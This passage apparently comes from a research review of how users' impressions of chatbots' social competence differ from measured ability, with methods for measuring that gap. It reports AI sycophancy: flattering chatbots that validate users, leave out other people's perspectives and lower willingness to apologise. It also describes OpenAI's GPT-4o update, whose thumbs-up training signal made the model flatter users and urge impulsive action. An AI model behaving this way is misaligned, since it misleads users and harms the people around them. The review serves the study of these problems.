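| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
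| Willing to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants thought the flattering reply was better and its source more capable, even though it made them less willing to repair the relationship. They often described the flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair". When they wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving advice, compared with 50% after the flattering advice.

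Cheng and colleagues found a likely reason in the replies. The flattering ones were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and nothing in such a reply reminds the user of what it leaves out. Making the style warmer or more neutral didn't change the effect on people's judgement. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

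In the vignettes, the second premise clearly fails if one accepts the Reddit community's verdict as the standard. (The researchers also compared models and humans using other baselines, such as online workers' judgements, and got similar results.) The third experiment is harder to interpret because nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot disapproved whatever they told it. Someone whose flatmate really had behaved badly might be right to feel better about herself and not to apologise. The experiment shows that people prefer agreement and that it changes what they intend to do, but it can't show that the agreeable advice was worse in each case.

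The researchers also didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Except for the letters, they measured only intentions. They didn't ask later whether anyone had apologised or whether the relationship had recovered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how it relied on users' approval in deciding to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

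In training, a model learns to produce replies that score well on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

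Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it at the time. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

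This is OpenAI's own early account, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI made several changes at once and says each may have contributed. The launch decision is clearer evidence. OpenAI wrongly concluded from users' satisfaction that the model was fit for release, which is much the same inference as in the substitution argument.

The expert testers also relied on their impressions of the model, and they were right to be uneasy, so this was not a failure of impressions in general. User feedback after the launch was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem. OpenAI also remarks that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Complaints seem to be better evidence of failure than praise is of success, because people rarely complain about a reply that pleases them, even if it is wrong. A company could therefore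 use negative ratings to detect problems without treating positive ratings as proof of success.

Training on people's preferences doesn't always make a model more harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and that developers use to steer training. Theirs had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't change the share of harmful replies much.

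OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over behavioural problems even when trials with users look good, so user approval would in effect no longer be enough.

### When the aim is to feel understood

The best defence of relying on people's impressions starts from what they want. Someone whose father died last month may write to a chatbot because she wants to feel less alone. If she does feel less alone afterwards, the conversation has achieved its purpose, even if an expert finds the replies clichéd. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, so such cases aren't unusual.

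Two studies also suggest that such conversations can help people. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot improved people's well-being in the moment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports gains in positive feelings in a six-week randomised trial at US colleges. The trial studied Flourish, an app in which a chatbot holds short conversations and recommends coping strategies.

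The defence is right that feelings can be the result that matters. The grieving woman is the best authority on whether she feels less lonely, but she can be mistaken about whether the chatbot understood her. If it comforts her, it has done something useful, and evaluators should give it credit for that. They shouldn't give it credit for reading people well, because a stock phrase at the right moment might have comforted her just as much.

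A user may want different things from different conversations. One user interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) was happy for a chatbot to agree with her when she was venting, but wanted it to stay neutral about an argument with her husband. Another wanted it to tell him courteously when he was "thinking the wrong way". When users ask for a second opinion, feeling good about the conversation doesn't show that they got one.

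The defence also hardly applies to people outside the conversation. If chatbot B makes the woman with the wedding feel good about her decision, her sister may be worse off as a result. Cheng and colleagues' participants felt better about themselves partly because the flattering advice left the other person out.

Even when a chatbot affects only its user, how the user feels right after a conversation may not last. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, participants' feeling of being understood declined by 1.7 points a week, while their sadness at saying goodbye to the chatbot rose by 1.9. At the end, the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. The Flourish trial had a better result, but it studied students using an app built around coping strategies, so the two findings don't contradict each other. To find out whether a companion chatbot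 helps people, evaluators need to ask about their lives as well as the chatbot, and ask again after some weeks. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators also need to include people who would rather have talked to a human.

### What each mistake costs

The harm from a wrong impression depends partly on what the user would otherwise have relied on. In the example of the two chatbots, A read 85 of 100 messages correctly and B read 50. Suppose the user would read 70 correctly on her own. She would then lose 15 correct readings (85 − 70) by wrongly dismissing A, and 20 (70 − 50) by wrongly following B.

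| Correct readings without a chatbot | Lost by dismissing A | Lost by following B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 15 | 20 |
| 55 of 100 | 30 | 5 |

For a user who is poor at reading people, under-attribution is the worse mistake in this example. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, although hurting a sister is worse than making an unnecessary phone call.

#### Misplaced reliance

Researchers have measured some of the harm that over-attribution can do, including the drop in willingness to apologise and the regretted messages in Sharma and colleagues' transcripts. The most common severe risk in those transcripts was the risk of a distorted view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Such risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for every line of a romantic exchange, including the emojis and how many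 hours to wait before replying.

The one-in-1,000 figure counts conversations in which harm could occur, whether or not it did. The researchers saw single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users did next, and they would have missed any regret that came a week later. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rare problem affects many people, but nobody has a good estimate of how many relationships have suffered. Not all of this harm comes from overestimating a chatbot's social ability, as some people may just enjoy being told they are right.

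Researchers fear lasting dependence on chatbots but have not yet clearly shown it. Kirk and colleagues' friendlier chatbots raised reliance by 2.7 points out of 100 and sadness at parting by 6. These effects are modest, and relying on a chatbot is a mistake only if its help is poor or crowds out something better. Kirk and colleagues worry that people will keep wanting AI company when they no longer enjoy it much. A four-week trial can show the start of this pattern but not its long-term effects.

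#### Private matters

People may also tell a chatbot more if it seems to understand them. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US users, and almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Chatbots encouraged this most by remembering earlier details and acknowledging users' feelings. Some users had talked about grief, trauma or conflicts with other people. Most users took no steps to protect their privacy.

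Almost all of these users regarded the chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most said it couldn't share their emotions or care about them. Some found it easier to confide in the chatbot for this reason, since they didn't need to feel embarrassed in front of a program. So reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings may do little to protect their privacy. A few assumed that a company offering an empathic chatbot would also take better care of their data, though empathic wording is no evidence of that.

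The interviews can't show how much more people disclose, because the researchers recruited only people who had found a chatbot empathic and relied on their memories. Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests that friendliness has a small effect. The friendlier versions made people 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, on a scale from 0 to 100, while discussing emotional topics instead of politics made a difference of 6.7 points. Comfort averaged 68 and was high in every group, even with the more distant chatbots.

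Both studies concern disclosure, and neither followed the information after people had shared it. They therefore don't show whether a company or a thief later misused it, which is the harm people fear. That risk is the same whether or not the chatbot actually understands its users, so it remains even when people's impressions of the chatbot's competence are accurate.

#### Help that people turn down

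The harm from under-attribution is harder to see because it consists of missed benefits. A student who thinks a chatbot can't help with her low mood never installs the app, so she doesn't appear in its ratings or transcripts. The Flourish trial gives some idea of what she might be missing, but we can't tell from it how many students refuse to use a chatbot, or whether they refuse because they underestimate its abilities.

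Refusing to use a chatbot doesn't prove that someone underestimates its competence, since they may want a person's attention or prefer not to share their troubles with a company. To measure what people lose by underestimating a chatbot, a researcher could ask them beforehand how well they expect it to do and record who declines to use it. The researcher could then offer it again to a random subset of those who declined and encourage them to try it, which would show whether they had been wrong to refuse. A company that studies only its own users will hear mostly from people who already thought the chatbot worth trying.

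## How to measure both in one study

To find over-attribution or under-attribution, a study has to measure both how socially competent people believe an AI is and how competent it actually is. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) came close by measuring how accurately a responder read someone's emotions and how the response made that person feel.

### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

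The experiment had three stages:

1. Each of 501 people recorded a description of a complicated situation in their life. They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust.
2. Another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply. The people had instructions to make the other person feel understood, and Bing Chat had instructions to respond empathetically. The researchers kept the length of the replies similar. The responders also estimated the six emotion ratings.
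3. The 456 people who came back read their reply under a label that named either a human or Bing Chat as its author, whether or not this was true. They then rated the reply and the responder.

The distance between the estimates and the feelings the person reported measures tested social competence. The later ratings measure the impression. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean university course page on statistics, reanalyzes the study's public data and gives these averages on seven-point scales.

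| Rating | AI wrote it | Human wrote it | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| The reply was accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| The responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| I feel connected to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label reduced that feeling by about the same amount, so correctly labelled AI replies did about as well as correctly labelled human ones. The label had a smaller effect on whether people found the reply accurate (0.31 points) than on whether they thought the responder had understood them (0.71). Perhaps some people accepted that Bing Chat had described their situation correctly but doubted that a program understands anything.

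Bing Chat was also somewhat better at detecting emotions. In the 221 cases where a person and Bing Chat both estimated the same individual's ratings of the six emotions, the person's estimates were off by an average of 1.49 points and Bing Chat's by 1.29. Its lead was clearest for sadness (1.25 compared with 1.58). For anger, both were off by 1.61. The human responders had no training, according to a news release from the researchers' university (USC, 2024), so crisis workers or close friends might have done better.

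So the author with the better test result also made the better impression. But the label changed the impression by 0.68 points without changing the test result, because the responders had made their estimates before anyone saw a label. Someone who had only the ratings couldn't tell whether a better impression came from the author's performance or from the label.

The study can't show whether people gave Bing Chat too much credit, because the researchers didn't ask them how close they expected the estimates to be. We also don't know whether people felt more heard by responders who read them more accurately. The course page doesn't include this analysis, but anyone could run it because the public data contain both numbers for each person.

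### Calculating the attribution gap

If users predict a success rate and the system then takes the test, both numbers are percentages. For ability *i*, the attribution gap is

Gᵢ = Pᵢ − Mᵢ

where Pᵢ is the success users predict on average and Mᵢ is the success the researcher measures.

In a hypothetical study, a chatbot reads 100 text messages. For each one, it names the sender's emotion, predicts the sender's next reply, and says whether the sender meant what they wrote. The senders have already told the researcher the answers.

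| Ability | Predicted success | Measured success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the sender's emotion | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| Predicting the sender's next reply | 70% | 72% | −2 |
| Telling whether the sender meant it | 60% | 35% | +25 |

The mean gap is (−10 − 2 + 25) / 3 = +4.3 points. This makes users' judgments look more accurate than they are, because the negative gaps partly cancel the gap of +25 on the ability that matters most to a woman whose sister has just texted "Fine". Averaging the gaps without their signs gives the mean absolute gap, (10 + 2 + 25) / 3 = 12.3 points. This shows that users misjudge the chatbot, but not in which direction or on which abilities, so a study should publish the separate gaps too.

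Both numbers in a gap are estimates. If n users make predictions with a standard deviation of s, and the test has k items, the standard error of the gap is roughly

SE = √( s²/n + M(100 − M)/k )

Suppose 50 users made the predictions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. For the third ability, the gap of +25 has a standard error of √(8 + 22.75) = 5.5 and a 95% interval of about +14 to +36. The interval for predicting replies is −12 to +8, so this study couldn't show whether users overestimate or underestimate that ability. With 20 messages instead of 100, even the +25 gap would have an interval of about +3 to +47. Adding users wouldn't narrow these intervals much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the short test.

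Users' predictions also have to be about the items on the test. If users think of messages from their own friends while the chatbot is tested on invented stories, some of the gap between predicted and actual scores will come from the difference between those messages and the stories. Researchers can avoid this by showing users a few sample items first. They should also tell users what score guessing would get, since a user who doesn't know that guessing gets about 50% on a two-choice test may predict 40% for a chatbot she considers fairly good.

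### Letting users predict and then testing the system

The simplest way to get these numbers takes four steps:

1. The researcher describes the task and shows sample items.
2. Users predict how many of 100 such items the system will get right.
3. They use the system for a while and predict again.
4. The system takes the test, and the researcher calculates the gap for both predictions.

Two predictions are better than one because a rating after use partly depends on what the person expected. In six studies of support from AI, with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people thought the AI had exceeded their expectations. A mediocre system can exceed expectations if people expected very little, and the earlier prediction shows how much they expected.

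Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how such beliefs change. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in law, mathematics, reasoning and other fields.

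People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers began to select pairs more likely to have an effect. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People also seem to generalise by topic and difficulty. An error on an easy question makes them doubt the model they are judging on harder ones, while a correct answer to an easy question has little effect on their estimates.

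Such generalisations can go wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about what David Hume thought morality rests on, people were more confident that it could say which of two short scenarios described something clearly morally wrong, but it answered that question incorrectly. People seem likely to make a similar mistake about social abilities, for example if a chatbot explains the psychology of sarcasm well and then misses sarcasm in a text message.

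Vafa and colleagues prove mathematically that a more capable model can serve its users worse. In an invented example, chatbot C reads 90% of messages between friends correctly and 30% of work emails. Chatbot D reads 90% and 50%, so it is at least as accurate as C on both. A user sees C fail on an email and from then on uses it only for messages from friends, where it is right 90% of the time. She sees D get an email right and uses it equally for both, so it is right (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% of the time. If she would have read 70% of the emails correctly herself, she is worse off with D than with C.

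Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users were assumed to rely on a model if they thought it was more than 50% likely to be right. When the threshold was 99%, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the best model, the much smaller Alpaca 7B. The second result is weak evidence because the difference is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs also came from BERT, not from asking people about GPT-4, and the survey participants judged hypothetical, unnamed models.

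#### Confidence in single answers

Users can also judge the system's answers one by one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions covered general and academic knowledge, but researchers could do the same with a chatbot's interpretations of text messages.

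The study used two measures that add something to the average gap. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by how confident people were, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose people are 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 50, of which 80% are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the attribution gap is zero. But confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and 30 points too low in the second, so the calibration error is 30 points.

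The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that people are more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A user who is 70% confident in every answer from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time has no attribution gap and no calibration error, but her AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because she can't tell which answers to ignore.

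The participants did only slightly better than that, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. So these probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that users didn't get from the explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer, people became better calibrated and better at telling right from wrong answers. This didn't help them choose better answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions, probably because most didn't know the subject.

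Steyvers and colleagues also report that people overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly, and PaLM2 only 50% of its own. Anyone who expected an ordinary mix of questions would look overconfident in the models on such a set. An evaluator who wants to know whether users overestimate a chatbot should choose messages like those users send it.

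### Varying style and ability separately

A gap shows that people are wrong, but not why. To find the cause, researchers can build versions of a system that differ in style, in ability or in both:

1. They collect messages whose senders have said what they meant.
2. For each message, they write a correct and an incorrect reading, each in a warm and a flat wording.
3. They combine these into four chatbots. Two give the correct reading for 85 of 100 messages and two for 50, and one of each pair is warm.
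4. Coders who don't know the purpose of the study check that the warm and flat wordings contain the same reading.
5. Each user sees a sample of replies from one randomly assigned chatbot and predicts how many of the 100 messages it reads correctly.

In this invented result, the numbers are the users' average predictions.

| | Warm | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads 85 of 100 correctly** | 78 | 64 |
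| **Reads 50 of 100 correctly** | 72 | 58 |

The more accurate chatbots score 35 points higher than the others, but users predict a difference of only 6 points (78 − 72, or 64 − 58). Warmth doesn't change how many messages a chatbot reads correctly, but it raises users' predictions by 14 points (78 − 64, or 72 − 58), so these users would be judging mostly by style.

They might do so because warmth impresses them, or because they can't see what the sender meant and have nothing else to judge by. The researchers could separate the two explanations by telling a second group, after each reply, whether the reading was correct. If warmth still raised this group's predictions by 14 points, lack of information couldn't be the whole reason.

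In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), participants discussed a simulated computer problem with a customer service chatbot that was either emotionally sensitive or not. About two-thirds said the chatbot had solved their problem, and this share was the same for both versions. But participants trusted the sensitive version more and thought it was more competent.

The results are preliminary, and the study measured success by participants' own reports. Participants could be wrong about whether an answer would work, though this is easier to check for a computer problem than for a problem involving a sister's feelings. Both versions solved about the same share of problems, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a difference in ability. Testing that would have required two more versions that solved fewer problems.

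Yin and colleagues' experiment also had four groups, but it didn't separate style from ability, because Bing Chat's replies differed from the human ones in both. Outside raters scored Bing Chat's replies higher on emotional support (5.76 compared with 4.64 out of 7) and lower on practical advice (3.28 compared with 4.31). People may have felt more heard because Bing Chat recognised their emotions better or because it comforted them instead of telling them what to do.

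Prewritten replies give the researcher full control, but they are less realistic than a live chatbot. A researcher who instead tells or trains a model to be warm must retest every version, because the change in style may also change the model's accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

### Three records of one conversation

Both designs so far use other people's messages. A user who talks about her own life can supply the criterion herself:

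1. She tells the chatbot about a situation that is on her mind.
2. Before she reads its reply, she privately rates her emotions, for example the six that Yin and colleagues used.
3. After the conversation, the researcher gives the transcript to the same model and asks it to estimate her ratings. She doesn't see the estimates.
4. She rates how understood she felt, and predicts how many of the six estimates are within one point of her own ratings.
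5. The researcher compares all three records.

If she predicts that the model will get five of six right and it gets three, the gap is 83 − 50 = +33 percentage points. Over many conversations, the researcher can also check whether people feel more understood when the model reads them more accurately. If the two are unrelated, feeling understood is not evidence that the model read the person accurately.

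Psychologists have used both kinds of measurement with people. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* describes a test in which participants watch videos of someone telling a personal story and turn a dial to show how positive or negative the speaker feels. Their score is the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's own.

To measure people's impression of the AI, researchers could use the questionnaire about conversations developed in *Feeling heard*. Its central item is "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)". Other items cover whether people could speak freely, whether the other person showed attention, empathy and respect, and whether the two found common ground. The questionnaire was written for conversations between people, so researchers would need to check which items make sense for a chatbot.

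A study of whether a chatbot detects changes in a user's mood should use the correlation between its estimates and the user's own ratings, while a study of how accurately it estimates how bad the user feels should use the error. Suppose a user rates her sadness at 2, 4 and 6 at three points in a conversation, and the chatbot estimates 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is perfect because the estimates rise by the same amount as her ratings, but each estimate is one point too low.

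A chatbot can also do fairly well without detecting how a particular user feels. People who describe a difficult situation are usually rather sad and not very happy, so a program that ignored the text and always gave the average ratings of earlier users would often be close. Researchers should report this program's error next to the chatbot's. Bing Chat's error of 1.29 points would be impressive if the program's were 2.5, but not if it were 1.3.

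The user's own ratings may be wrong. She may not realise that she is angry, or may not want to admit it, and a chatbot that correctly noticed her anger would lose points. Asking about events as well as feelings would help, for example whether she later told her sister that she was annoyed. Estimating her emotions correctly when asked (literal theory of mind) does not guarantee that a model will take them into account in its reply (functional theory of mind), so the researcher needs to score the reply separately.

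### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

If a study measures several abilities in several ways, researchers can check whether ratings and tests agree on each ability. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method for this called the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even if the methods differ, and should agree more with each other than with measures of another trait. If all scores from one method agree regardless of the trait, they probably reflect the method.

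*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, a study of people, reports nearly all the correlations for a small matrix of two traits and two methods. The traits are cognitive empathy (recognising what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing it). The methods are a self-report questionnaire and the Multifaceted Empathy Test.

| | Questionnaire: recognising | Questionnaire: sharing | Test: recognising |
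|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaire: sharing** | 0.42 | | |
| **Test: recognising** | **−0.06** | not given | |
| **Test: sharing** | 0.25 | **0.31** | −0.06 |

The bold numbers are the correlations between two measures of the same trait, so they should be the highest. The correlation is 0.31 for sharing feelings and −0.06 for recognising feelings. The second is not significantly different from zero, so people who said they were good at recognising feelings did no better on the test. The highest number in the table is the 0.42 between the two questionnaire scales, which measure different traits with the same method.

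The agreement on sharing feelings is less impressive because the test's measure of sharing is also a self-rating. As *Cognitive flexibility as a protective factor for empathy* describes the test, participants see 40 photographs of emotional scenes. To measure recognition, they choose the person's emotional state from four options, one of which is correct. To measure sharing, they rate how much they feel what the person is feeling on a scale from 1 to 9, with no correct answer. The two methods disagreed on recognition, which the test scores against correct answers.

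Other studies also find that people's ratings of their own empathy poorly predict their ability. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) combined the results of many studies and found that self-ratings explained only about 1% of the differences in people's test scores, a correlation of about 0.1.

These were people's ratings of themselves, while a user who rates a chatbot isn't rating herself. Her rating could be more accurate, because she has no pride at stake and has seen what the chatbot wrote, or less accurate, because she may have used it for only ten minutes and a company may have designed it to please her. The human result is a good reason to check whether ratings of a chatbot match its test scores, but we can't use it to predict how closely they will match.

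#### A matrix for chatbots

In a study of chatbots, the traits could be recognising emotions and predicting behaviour, and the methods could be a test and users' predictions. Correlations across chatbots would then show whether those that users think are good at recognising emotions also do well on the test.

The study needs many chatbots, because a correlation across ten has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, and across 30 it has to exceed 0.36. Researchers can increase the number by including older models and different prompts, but versions of the same model aren't independent of each other.

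An unreliable test also lowers the correlation, even if users judge competence accurately. The highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.9 for the users' average ratings and 0.5 for a short test, this is √0.45 = 0.67. A correlation of 0.5 would then be fairly high, and the researcher should lengthen the test before concluding that users are poor judges.

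Campbell and Fiske wanted to know whether two methods measure the same thing, so they took a low correlation to mean that something was wrong with at least one of the measures. In a study of perceived and actual social competence, ratings are meant to measure what people believe about the system, and tests are meant to measure what it can do. Both measures can be good and still disagree, in which case the disagreement is a result of the study. A low correlation is a problem only for someone who wants to use ratings in place of a test.

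A high correlation doesn't rule out an attribution gap. If users predict scores of 90%, 80% and 70% for three chatbots that score 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is perfect. Users would choose the best chatbot, but they would trust it too much because they overestimate each one by 30 percentage points.

### What to report

Mathur and colleagues advise separating what an agent reliably does from what users attribute to it. This is easier if a paper gives the same details for both.

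| | Tested social competence | Attributed social intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | The items, where the key comes from, and the score for guessing | The exact question, the ability it names, and whether people answered before or after use |
| **Model version** | The full name and date of the version tested | The version people used, or what they were told about it |
| **Prompt** | All instructions to the model | All instructions and definitions people read, and any source label |
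| **Raters** | Who wrote or applied the key, and how well they agreed | Who the people were, how many took part, and who dropped out |
| **Uncertainty** | An interval that reflects the number of items and repeated runs | An interval that reflects the number of people, and how much they disagreed |

Vague model names are a common problem. Steyvers and colleagues call one of their models GPT-4o, but their description of the method specifies gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. "Bing Chat" names a product, and a company can change the model behind a product without renaming it. If users rate a chatbot in March and researchers test it in June, the two results may belong to different models, in which case the gap between them would mean very little.

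It also matters whether raters received the reply themselves or only read one sent to someone else. In Yin and colleagues' follow-up, outside raters and recipients favoured Bing Chat's replies by a similar margin. But outside raters' scores for how much emotional support a reply gave explained only about 3% of the variation in how heard the recipients felt. Outside raters may therefore be good enough for comparing two systems on average, but a poor guide to how a particular person took a reply.

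A paper should also state whether people expressed their beliefs themselves or a program estimated them, as BERT did in Vafa and colleagues' comparison of models. It should also state whether an AI judge assigned any of the test scores.

A short report on chatbot B, which writes warmly and guesses, could read as follows (the details are invented). The 3 March version, with its standard instructions, judged whether the senders of 100 text messages had meant what they wrote. It agreed with the senders on 50 (95% interval 40 to 60), the number expected from guessing. Fifty adults recruited online chatted with the same version for ten minutes, saw five sample messages, and then predicted, on average, that it would agree with the senders on 80 (74 to 86). The attribution gap for this ability is +30 points (19 to 41).
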